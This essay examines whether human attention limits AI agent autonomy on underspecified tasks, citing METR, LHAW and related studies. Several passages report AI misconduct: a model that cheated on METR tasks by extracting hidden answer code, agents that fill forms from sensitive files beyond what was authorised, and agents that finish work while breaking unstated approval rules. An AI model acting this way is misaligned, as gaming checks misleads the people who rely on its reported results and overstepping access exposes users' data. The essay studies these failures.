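# Human attention as the limit on AI agent autonomy in underspecified tasks

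## Long-running agents and the human input they need

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor, a company database or an email account, to carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each reply, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs to check in with a person. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both agents. Codex began as a tool for programmers, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data.

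An agent starts from a goal and works out its steps while it runs, whereas an ordinary program follows steps a programmer set beforehand. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". People usually state such goals in everyday language, and Foster adds that they are often underspecified.

A turn begins when an agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the length of turns to measure how long agents work alone, and most turns in Claude Code end within a minute. Some agents run for far longer. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) writes in *Long-running Agents* that "long-running" can mean reasoning over many dependent steps, a process that stays up for hours or days, or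 an agent that continues across tasks and builds up a memory of its user.

When an agent can run for hours, people can hand it a task, leave, and come back later to a result. They may start other agents in the meantime. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study of how people use Codex, describes the heaviest users inside OpenAI as delegating, monitoring, reviewing and coordinating several streams of work. If an agent needs something while its user is away, it can pause. Osmani explains that newer platforms keep a paused agent's reasoning, working memory and pending action intact, and that the agent uses no computing power while it waits. A six-hour wait may still make the task finish six hours late.

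The usual measure of how much an agent can do is its time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is one half, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not the agent's running time, which is typically several times shorter on tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states explicitly that the horizon does not show how long an agent can act autonomously. Horizons have grown so long that METR calls its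 measurements above 16 hours unreliable. However, METR designs its tasks to be "self-contained and well-specified", with success criteria that a program can check.

### A sales report without a time zone

Much of the work that people hand over is less fully specified. Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to "build a report on our daily sales" and goes into a meeting. The agent finds the completed orders in the database and begins to add up sales by day, but the manager didn't say which time zone defines a day. When a customer in Los Angeles places an order at 11:30 on Monday evening, it is already 2:30 on Tuesday morning in New York. The sums would be correct in either time zone, but the daily totals would differ. If the manager wants to compare Monday's sales with what the New York office spent on advertising that day, the report needs to use New York time.

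In a hypothetical example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), a Codex agent has stopped work to ask a person about a time zone. A second agent, working on a checkout page, is waiting for the same person to say whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

A task like the sales report is underspecified, meaning that its instructions leave out information that a good result depends on. Each missing piece of information is a missing requirement. The agent can search for it, since an earlier report may include a note on the convention, but searching takes time and may fail. It can work on parts that don't depend on the answer, such as the page layout and the code that fetches the orders. It can also guess, or it can ask. Asking creates an interruption, which is a request for human input after the initial instruction.

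Asking early can help because, as Wang and colleagues note, the person can answer while the agent carries on with other parts of the task. But every question needs the same person's attention, and one that the agent could have settled alone may hold up another that it couldn't. Answering also takes much more attention than typing "New York" does, because the manager has to stop following the meeting and recall which report this is and what it was for.

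An agent that can handle tasks lasting many hours may be able to write every line of this report, but its skill with databases doesn't help it know which day the manager meant.

### The bottleneck argument

Cases like this one suggest that agent work in general is now limited by the attention of the people who commission it, and no longer by the agent's competence. The bottleneck argument has four premises and a conclusion.

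1. Open-ended tasks leave out information on which success depends.
2. Much of that information can come only from the person, at moments that nobody knows in advance.
3. Supplying it uses the person's attention, which does not grow with the number or the length of agent runs.
4. Neither reviewing the work afterwards nor organising it better removes the demand.

Conclusion: on such tasks attention, not capability, limits how much useful autonomy agents deliver.

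"Useful autonomy" here means work that an agent does alone and that the person can then use. An agent that spends the night on a report that uses the wrong time zone has worked autonomously for eight hours but produced very little of use. Saying that attention is the limit means that another hour of the manager's attention would improve the results more than a better model would. This claim does not cover well-specified tasks, where the agent has nothing to ask.

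Open-ended tasks leave details unspecified, but an agent needs human input only on the details that matter. For example, if a shop's customers and staff all live in one city, an agent would waste the manager's time by asking about time zones.

Wang and colleagues give examples of gaps that look like questions for a person but may have answers on file: a specification in the records of earlier purchases, the intended behaviour of a program in its existing tests, or a travel preference in somebody's emails. Anthropic likewise distinguishes gaps that an agent can research from "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle". If the finance department has always closed its books on New York time, the sales agent can find that out. A more capable agent will search and guess better, so part of the apparent shortage of human attention is due to the agent's limited capability. The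 argument that attention limits autonomy holds for the remaining gaps, which concern things the person never wrote down or hasn't yet decided. Nobody can determine by reasoning alone how many of these there are.

When an agent asks its questions also matters. If it could foresee them all, it could ask them in the first five minutes and the manager could go to the meeting undisturbed. This is hard because some questions arise only during the work. In the sales report example, neither the manager nor the agent had any reason to think about time zones until the agent saw the timestamps in the orders table.

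A person has the same number of working hours whether two or twenty agents are running, so the supply of attention is hardly in dispute. The demand is less certain because agents can reuse answers. Once the manager has said "New York", the agent can store the answer and not ask again. Osmani describes agents that learn over time what their user usually means by "the dashboard". If most answers carry over like this, demand could level off while the number of runs keeps rising. A firm can also assign more people to answer questions, but this helps only if they know what the manager wants.

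The boldest premise, that review and organisation do not eliminate the demand for human attention, is too weak to support the conclusion. If reviewing finished work removed nine in ten questions, some demand would remain, but attention might well stop being the limit. The argument needs the stronger premise that the remaining demand is large enough to hold agents back.

People who work with agents all day already describe human attention as the limit. OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, an account by a team that had Codex write a product of about a million lines of code, calls human time and attention "our one truly scarce resource". In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, an engineer who joined an OpenAI team that had switched entirely to Codex recalls that even his best colleagues lost track of their parallel sessions after a few hours on half a dozen tasks. He describes a limit of five sessions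 per person. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani advises programmers to run only as many agents as they can properly review, which for most of them is a low single-digit number.

This testimony comes from enthusiasts, and OpenAI, which does not blame the agents' capability, sells those agents. The testimony also supports a slightly different point from the argument above. These engineers were worn out mostly by keeping track of sessions and reading code, and they hardly mention questions about what somebody wanted.

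OpenAI responded by reorganising the work around a system called Symphony. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* reports that Symphony turns a team's task tracker into a control centre, where agents pick up open tickets by themselves and developers review the results. This may well free people from watching sessions, but a ticket that reads "build a report on our daily sales" leaves out the same details whether a person or a system assigns it.

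### Simon on attention

The idea that attention runs short where information is plentiful is much older than AI agents, and is usually traced to Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). In passages that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints, Simon argues that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient, and Simon told his friends that the true price of a newspaper includes the cost of reading it.

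Simon concluded from this that a new computer or department lightens the load on the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An agent that reads a year of orders and returns one page meets this condition, but one that returns a log of every step with eleven questions attached may not.

Organisation theorists took up this point long ago. Jonaityte and Warglien quote Simon's line in *Attention and Organizations*, a survey of how control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives steer attention inside firms. Foster applies the idea to agents. He argues that one person can supervise a single agent in detail but not hundreds, so agents need rules for escalation, which means passing a case up to someone with more knowledge or authority. Such rules have to balance the delay and the demand on attention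 against the risk that an agent acting alone does something irreversible.

The bottleneck argument shares Simon's premise that attention is scarce but applies it to a different problem. Simon's manager receives too much information, so a good filter helps, whereas the manager of the online shop has information that the agent lacks and a filter cannot supply. Simon's test still applies to how the agent asks for it. A question that includes the two candidate totals for Monday and a sentence on why they differ may take less of the manager's attention than a bare "Which time zone?", because the manager doesn't have to work out what the agent is talking about.

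### Answers, approvals and checks

The phrase "human in the loop" tends to cover three kinds of human input without distinguishing them. The manager can answer a question about the goal, for instance by saying that the day ends at midnight in New York. The manager can also approve an action, such as emailing the report to the whole sales team, or check a result, perhaps by comparing Monday's total with the payments that reached the bank. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a review system for Codex that divides reviews in nearly the same way. An ambiguity review looks for important choices that the instructions and the plan leave open. An adjustment review looks for changes of plan that may need the user's approval, and a result review tests whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusions.

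The argument that human attention limits agents depends mainly on their need for answers, since a person can often give approval in advance. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, so an agent may read a calendar freely but have to ask before it sends an invitation. Claude Code asks before every action by default, but many users eventually switch to auto-approve, which lets it act without asking each time. Anthropic also offers a middle option, Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and approves the agent's whole plan before work starts. The company introduced it partly because users faced with dozens of prompts sometimes stop paying attention to them.

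How often an agent stops for permission therefore depends largely on its settings and is a poor measure of how much its instructions left out. Turning on auto-approve could remove forty such stops and still leave the time zone unspecified.

When an agent stops to ask for input, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks a requirement or only access. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip, and their company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it pauses and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The policy already states the cap, so the user supplies only permission to open it, and a standing permission would have prevented the interruption. Requests for a missing password are similar, since the agent lacks access but may understand the goal.

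Checking happens after the work is done and takes longer the more work there is. Osmani calls auditing 24 hours of autonomous activity "a real human-time problem". People can pass some of the checking to automated tests or a second agent, which works well for many errors but badly for missing requirements. A second agent given the same seven-word instruction will confirm that the sums in the sales report are correct, but it can't tell from the instruction that the time zone is wrong. The manager could catch the mistake but may not, because a report in the wrong time zone looks like any other unless it states its time zone at the top.

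## What an underspecified task leaves out

The instruction "Build a report on our daily sales" is underspecified because it doesn't give the time zone, even though it seems simple and clearly worded. Yang, Shi and colleagues explain in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) that when an instruction omits essential requirements, several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

A task's difficulty is separate from how well it is specified. "Prove this theorem" may be too hard for any living mathematician, but it leaves nothing out, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. "Tidy my files" is easy to carry out but badly specified. Any agent can move and delete files, but it can't know whether four old drafts of a tax return are clutter.

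A request is ambiguous when its wording has more than one reading, as "Send the report to Alex" does in an office with two Alexes. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that ambiguity tends to be visible because the competing readings are in the request, whereas missing information gives no such sign. Other researchers treat ambiguity as one form of underspecification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In all three cases, agents succeeded less often when the information was missing than when it was ambiguous. This is consistent with missing information being harder to notice, although an ambiguous instruction also gives the agent more information to work with.

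A task is open-ended when many different results would be acceptable. It is underspecified when many results fit the instructions but only some of them are acceptable. "Write me a limerick about a cat" is open-ended, but it isn't underspecified if any decent limerick will do. The sales report is both, since the manager would accept many layouts but only one time zone.

Whether a request is underspecified also depends on who receives it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines the term relative to the available context, so the same request can be well specified in one setting and underspecified in another. A colleague who built last month's sales report, for example, may need nothing beyond the seven-word request.

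### Where the missing answer lies

The bottleneck argument claims that much of the missing information can come only from the person. Whether this is true depends on where each answer is, not on how many gaps there are. There are four possibilities, and all of them can occur in the sales report.

- The answer is in the person's head. The manager knows that the day should end at midnight in New York but has never written it down.
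- The answer is in records that the agent could search. Cancelled orders don't count as sales, and a note in last year's report says so.
- The answer doesn't exist yet. The manager opens the finished report, notices that sales jump every Saturday, and realises that they want each day compared with the same day a week earlier. Before they saw the chart they had no view on the matter.
- The answer is a decision that needs someone's authority. The report would be more useful with the names of the biggest customers, and the agent can read them in the database. Whoever is responsible for customer data has to decide whether the sales team may see them, and that may not be the manager.

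The agent can settle only one of the four questions without asking a person, using the note about cancelled orders. It can guess at the other three, perhaps correctly, but it can't look up anything that would confirm its guesses.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, studied a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In one example, a traveller wants a later flight. The agent can look up the ticket number without bothering the traveller, but if it never asks what "later" means, it books the wrong flight. Across 19,022 steps in such conversations, 89.1% of the cases concerned facts the agent could check, and 10.9% concerned things only the customer knew.

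These figures weaken the bottleneck argument, but customer service is an easy case for an agent. The company has a database of orders and bookings and a written policy, and the customer usually wants something narrow. Counting steps also doesn't show how much each one matters. An agent that doesn't ask what a customer means by "later" can get the booking wrong, however many look-ups it did correctly.

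Better records can supply some of the details that a user would otherwise have to provide. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, distinguishes between details that an agent can infer from the user's past activity and details it has to ask for. Past activity reveals stable habits but not the circumstances of the present occasion. Twenty past restaurant bookings may show that someone likes to eat early, but not that tonight's guest is allergic to nuts.

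Recorded information helps an agent only if the agent looks for it. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on each of two benchmarks and found that the agent had acted without first getting the information it needed in 8 failures on one and 11 on the other. Agents also ask people for the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents work on a computer for simulated users, only 24% of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded at the same task when it worked from the original request and asked nothing.

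### Preferences that form along the way

A person who hasn't stated a preference may not have one yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, a participant could answer the agent's question, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten outright. Participants who asked for examples went on to state a preference in 85% of cases, and those who asked for an explanation did so in 75%. The purchase was imaginary, and the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, even though some may have been only polite replies.

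The same researchers built a shopping benchmark with simulated customers who form preferences in this way. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the full list of preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to work with a customer over five turns of conversation, the two found the right item 27.6% of the time. The result shows that an agent can search well and still fail because nobody has yet worked out what to search for. It doesn't show how common such customers are, because the simulated ones were designed to behave this way.

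Asking a person at the start what they want, without showing examples, can't reveal a preference they haven't formed. Examples sometimes help them form one, and a clothes shop has its examples ready before the conversation begins. For the sales report, the relevant example is the report itself. A mock-up with invented figures might settle the layout with the manager, but the Saturday jump appears only in the real totals. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the same problem in market research, where consumers in 2006 could not have asked for a touchscreen phone because they had never come across one.

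Seeing a result doesn't always lead people to form a preference. A participant in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) associated shadows and rounded edges with finished products, so it didn't at first occur to him that he could change the design. A polished sales report may likewise discourage a manager from asking for changes, which is one reason rough drafts can be better at bringing out preferences.

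### Decisions that are not the agent's to make

The agent can find the customer names by searching the database, but that doesn't settle whether it should use them. *GapLeak* (2026) describes this problem with web forms. When a form asks for information that the user hasn't provided and the authorised sources don't contain, the agent can often find it in more sensitive files it can access. A person might skip the field or give up on the website, but an agent may fill it in from those files.

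Huang and colleagues measured how agents behave when they don't know the limits of a task. When restrictions and approval rules were vague or unstated, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with those rules fell by 73 points. The drop in compliance doesn't prove that the agents were reckless, since they could hardly obey rules that nobody had told them. It is still worrying that they finished the work, because a manager who looked only at the output would have no reason to suspect that an agent had broken a rule.

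*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an agent makes a decision on the user's behalf when it fills in a missing value. It recommends that requests for approval name the specific action and its key details. "May I show the sales team the names of our 20 largest customers?" gives someone a specific decision to make, unlike "Proceed?", which mostly prompts a click.

### Why nobody writes everything down

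To specify the task completely, the manager would have to think about time zones, cancelled orders, currencies, gift cards and customer names before the agent started, and many of these would turn out not to matter. Writing instructions also takes attention, at the point when the manager knows least about the data.

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts. An ideal contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance, but real contracts fall far short of this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It makes no exceptions, but the parties surely didn't intend to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

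Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect several reasons for such gaps. People can't foresee every circumstance, and even when they can foresee one, thinking through and drafting a clause for it may take more effort than the clause is worth. Some conditions are hard to describe clearly, or a court couldn't verify them. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a third party decide. A manager who waits to see the first version before choosing a comparison is similarly putting off a decision until more information is available.

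When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone needs the authority to decide what to do, and economists have closely studied who that should be. Many gaps never require such a decision because the parties share a culture and a legal system that supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying a worker for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot whose reward depends only on the boxes would knock the vase over. They were writing about reward functions, the numerical scores that developers use to train AI systems, but instructions in everyday language resemble contracts even more closely.

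Long specifications also cause problems. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, somebody also has to review the specification, which may contradict itself or fail to say what its author meant. The essay recommends more detail for predictable work that software can test, such as moving data between systems, and less for exploratory work, where too much detail removes the flexibility that makes an agent useful. Yang and colleagues also found that models followed stated requirements less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle longer lists better.

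### Briefs for a colleague and for an AI

People who use agents heavily write more for them than they would for a human. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people from their own institution, Google DeepMind, mostly software engineers, researchers and designers with long experience of AI tools. Each participant imagined managing a new team member and chose a complex project that would take a few months. They then had 20 minutes to write each of two briefs for the project, one for a human colleague and one for a competent AI that could run code, search the internet and write documents. They gave an interview afterwards.

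The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the colleague 175. Petridis et al. compare the colleague's briefs to a compass, because they gave the goal and the reasons for caring about it but left the route open. The AI's briefs set the route. Every participant specified the AI's outputs in detail, and one asked for a score from 0 to 100 on how novel his research was. Half of them named the sources the AI should use. A participant planning a home renovation listed the city's building and planning departments for the AI, but said he would drop the list for a human expert, since he would be hiring the expert for knowing where to go.

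Many participants also wrote rules about when the AI had to stop. In a brief for a literature review, the AI had to get its search criteria approved before searching. The participants expected an AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Much of the extra text therefore spells out what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would call implied terms.

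A brief of 346 words is unlikely to cover several months of work fully, although participants said that their briefs felt complete. The rules for checking in also suggest that the writers expected questions. One participant said that people often start a project without "a clear picture" of what they want. Some wished for an AI that would question them first and help them write the brief.

The difference in length doesn't show that briefing an AI takes more attention. Participants had the same 20 minutes for both versions, and some said they condensed their thoughts for a colleague but would happily give an AI everything they had. Nobody ran the briefs, so the study can't show whether the longer ones would have produced better work. It documents what 16 technical people at one company believed agents needed, and those beliefs were based on the models of 2025 and may already be out of date.

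### Gaps that do not matter

A sceptic might reply that most gaps are harmless. The manager didn't specify a font, a file name or the order of the columns, but any sensible choice will do. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a gap benign when agents reliably fill it in and succeed.

Yang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They then left some out of the instructions. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, and for requirements about format the figure was 70.7%. Language models evidently supply many implied terms by themselves, unlike the robot with the vase.

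They do much worse with requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather, where the figure was 22.9%. The time zone in the sales report is one such requirement. Good defaults can also change when a model is updated. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the instructions didn't ask for it.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) helps show which gaps matter for agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Removing the scope of a question, such as its period or place, or replacing technical terms with vague ones made the reports cover noticeably less of what the full question required. Removing preferences about the answer, such as its format, generally did less harm, and often no detectable harm. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was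 missing.

Wen and colleagues took these categories from the logs of three junior researchers who had used such an agent for two weeks. They selected 203 conversations in which the researcher reworded a question after reading the answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. These users had left out things that they later cared enough about to add, but because the sample included only conversations with rewording, it doesn't measure the share of all requests that are underspecified. The logs also don't show whether the researchers knew these things from the start or learned them from the first answer.

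The first premise of the bottleneck argument is that open-ended tasks leave out information on which success depends. This is true of many tasks, but success depends on only a fraction of what an instruction omits. The second premise is that much of this information can come only from the person, and at unpredictable moments. Whether this is true depends more on the kind of work. Where records are good and the task resembles earlier ones, an agent can find most answers itself, and an experienced agent could ask for most of the rest in the first five minutes. The second premise is strongest for new work, where there are few records and the person is still working out what they want.

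## How far measured autonomy depends on well-specified tasks

The evidence that agents can do work that takes people many hours comes mostly from tasks with almost completely specified instructions. If the task were to write a daily sales report for a manager, for example, the instructions would specify the time zone, whether to count cancelled orders and the name of the output file, and a program would compare the daily totals with the correct ones. Passing would show that an agent can write the report, but not that it can notice what the manager forgot to mention.

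METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence of this kind. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, and 31 of these take a person eight hours or more. Most of the 228 tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR times people on the tasks, usually paid professionals working as fast as they can, and averages only the successful attempts. An agent gets much the same instructions and tools, and makes six separate attempts. It works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text, and then a program scores the result. The agent cannot consult a client, and the instructions are supposed to make that unnecessary.

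This design is fair because neither the professional nor the agent knows the project beforehand. But METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours, and someone who already knows the project might need far less time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

Real work is less tidy than METR's tasks, so for its original study METR listed 16 features that make a task messy and counted how many each task had. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives as examples an environment that changes during the work and success that a program can't fully judge. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. However, a task can be messy even when its requirements are complete, so this result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from incomplete instructions.

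### Time horizons in 2026

METR's time horizon estimates have become less certain as they have grown. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but The Decoder points out that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

The next measurement was even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, the model's time horizon is about 11 hours. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust.

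An automatic scorer evidently makes success easy to measure only if the agent does the work the scorer was meant to check. METR also believes the exact wording of a task affects how often agents cheat, so even these instructions may leave some doubt about what is allowed.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but fit the earlier trend.

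The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

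These failures may have come from a lack of judgement more than a lack of information. METR's researchers would struggle to write down everything that makes a test useful, but a good researcher could presumably design a useful test from a short request. If so, a better model might succeed with the same instructions.

### Work that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scoring with human review of an agent's work. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects alone, and its code passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR then inspected 15 results by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. It estimated that the four that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for people to do the original tasks.

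All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The instructions for these tasks were clear, and METR checked that none required private knowledge. One task was to write a function that splits text without breaking an emoji in half, and its instructions gave the function's exact form and linked to related code. Most of the agent's mistakes were failures to meet the standards of a mature project. Those standards were on record in the surrounding code, so a more capable agent could have learned them without using anyone's attention.

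A larger study followed in March 2026, when METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches written by AI. They also reviewed some human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. METR treated 68% as a full score, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests.

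Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the maintainer objected to it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. A sentence or two of feedback may well have been enough to make many of the patches acceptable. If so, those patches needed correction afterwards more than questions beforehand.

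In the same study, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores between the models of mid-2024 and those of late 2025. This suggests that some of the measured progress may not reach users, though METR calls the evidence weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to four points a year, far too small to distinguish from chance.

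Automatic scoring can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI found that problem descriptions in popular coding benchmarks don't always match the tests, because the original fixes came out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors. Some tests accept only the solution those people agreed on. An agent given only the description may therefore fail by missing a requirement that only the tests impose, even if its fix would have satisfied a person who wanted the bug fixed.

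### Why longer tasks are harder

Agents succeed less often on METR's longer tasks, although the instructions are supposed to be complete at every length, so missing requirements can't explain much of the decline. Long tasks may be harder because they depend more on judgement about what would be good. Instructions rarely spell this out, and agents may lack that judgement. A task that takes a programmer one minute, such as writing a ten-line function, is easy to define and score. An eight-hour task requires many design choices, and a month-long one usually involves talking to the people who want the software and keeping the code easy to change.

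Agents may also fail at long tasks for reasons that have little to do with instructions. Long tasks may require specialised know-how, for instance in cryptography, that is hard to find by searching. Small errors may also add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and a 25% chance of completing 138. Accumulated errors are probably part of the explanation, but a single error rate can't account for the very different horizons that METR finds in different kinds of work.

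Training may matter too, because developers can train a model on many more short tasks than long ones on the same budget, so long runs may be less familiar to it. The model's earlier mistakes also become part of the text it is continuing, which may make further mistakes more likely. Agents also seem to manage their time badly. To get the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, an agent has to decide when to abandon an approach, and agents often persist with one that isn't working.

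These explanations imply different uses for human attention. If errors simply add up, giving the agent ten more details about the goal won't make it much more reliable. If the agent lacks judgement about what would be good, details from the person should help, and should help more on longer tasks. A person could also rescue an agent that has spent five hours on a hopeless approach, but they would need to check in at the right time rather than know what the manager wants.

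### What happens when researchers delete information

The LHAW experiment by Pu and colleagues tests the effect of missing information more directly. It starts with long tasks that agents can mostly complete and deletes parts of the instructions. The deleted information belongs to one of four dimensions:

- the goal, meaning what to produce
- a constraint, such as a threshold or a method
- an input, such as the location of a file
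- the context, including jargon and local conventions

The missing time zone in the sales report would probably count as context, since the authors' examples of conventions include giving amounts in dollars.

An AI model first picks out the pieces of information in each instruction. It then rates how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and how easily the agent could recover the right one. Both ratings can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the priority for deletion is

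priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

An essential input file scores 0.5, because the agent may find it by listing the folder's contents. The required name of an output file scores 1 if the task fails without it, because nothing in the folder reveals that name.

Agents then attempt each shortened task several times. Pu and colleagues call a gap benign if agents reliably fill it in, outcome-critical if every attempt fails, and divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary. They discard cases where the deletion creates a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from "find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users.

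The resulting collection contains 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks. The table shows success rates on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents choose and use software tools. A model succeeded on a task if at least one of three attempts passed. The last column shows success rates when the model could ask a simulated user questions.

| Model | Full instructions | Information deleted | Deleted, but agent can ask |
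|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% or 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |

(Pu and colleagues give two different figures for Gemini 3 Pro.)

Success fell by more than half for every model, and asking recovered more than half of the loss in most cases. But the researchers chose the mix of gaps and made half of them outcome-critical. On those, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time without asking and 70% when it asked. On the benign gaps, it succeeded 90% of the time without asking. Benign ones might make up a much larger share of the gaps in an ordinary user's instructions, in which case the average fall would be much smaller.

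The results also depend on the kind of work. In SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real programs, average success fell from 91% to 73%, and asking raised it to 79%. Fewer of the gaps in these tasks were outcome-critical, which probably explains part of the smaller fall. Agents may also have found some of the answers in the code. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with office tasks, average success fell from 66% to 30%, and asking raised it only to 37%, even though the user was willing to answer.

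On the SWE-Bench Pro gaps classed as outcome-critical, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 45% of the time without asking, but GPT-5.2 never did. Whether an agent needs a piece of information from someone therefore depends partly on the agent, which makes it difficult to treat missing information and limited capability as separate causes of failure.

Studies disagree on whether vague wording is better than none. Pu and colleagues found that one model's success rate on the office tasks was 19% when they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", and 30% when they deleted the detail. They suspect that vague phrases encourage confident wrong guesses, while a deletion is easier to notice. In AM-Bench, however, Huang and colleagues found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous wording.

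#### The simulated user

In LHAW, an AI model plays the user who answers the agents' questions. It has the original instructions, can identify exactly what is missing and is always available. If an agent asks about anything else, the model tells it to use its best judgement. A human manager may be in a meeting, or may not have decided on an answer yet. Asking a person would probably recover less in practice, unless they also volunteer useful information that the agent didn't know to ask for.

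The agents often used this ideal user poorly. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, yet both gained 32 percentage points. An AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked any. The Gemini models more often asked too little.

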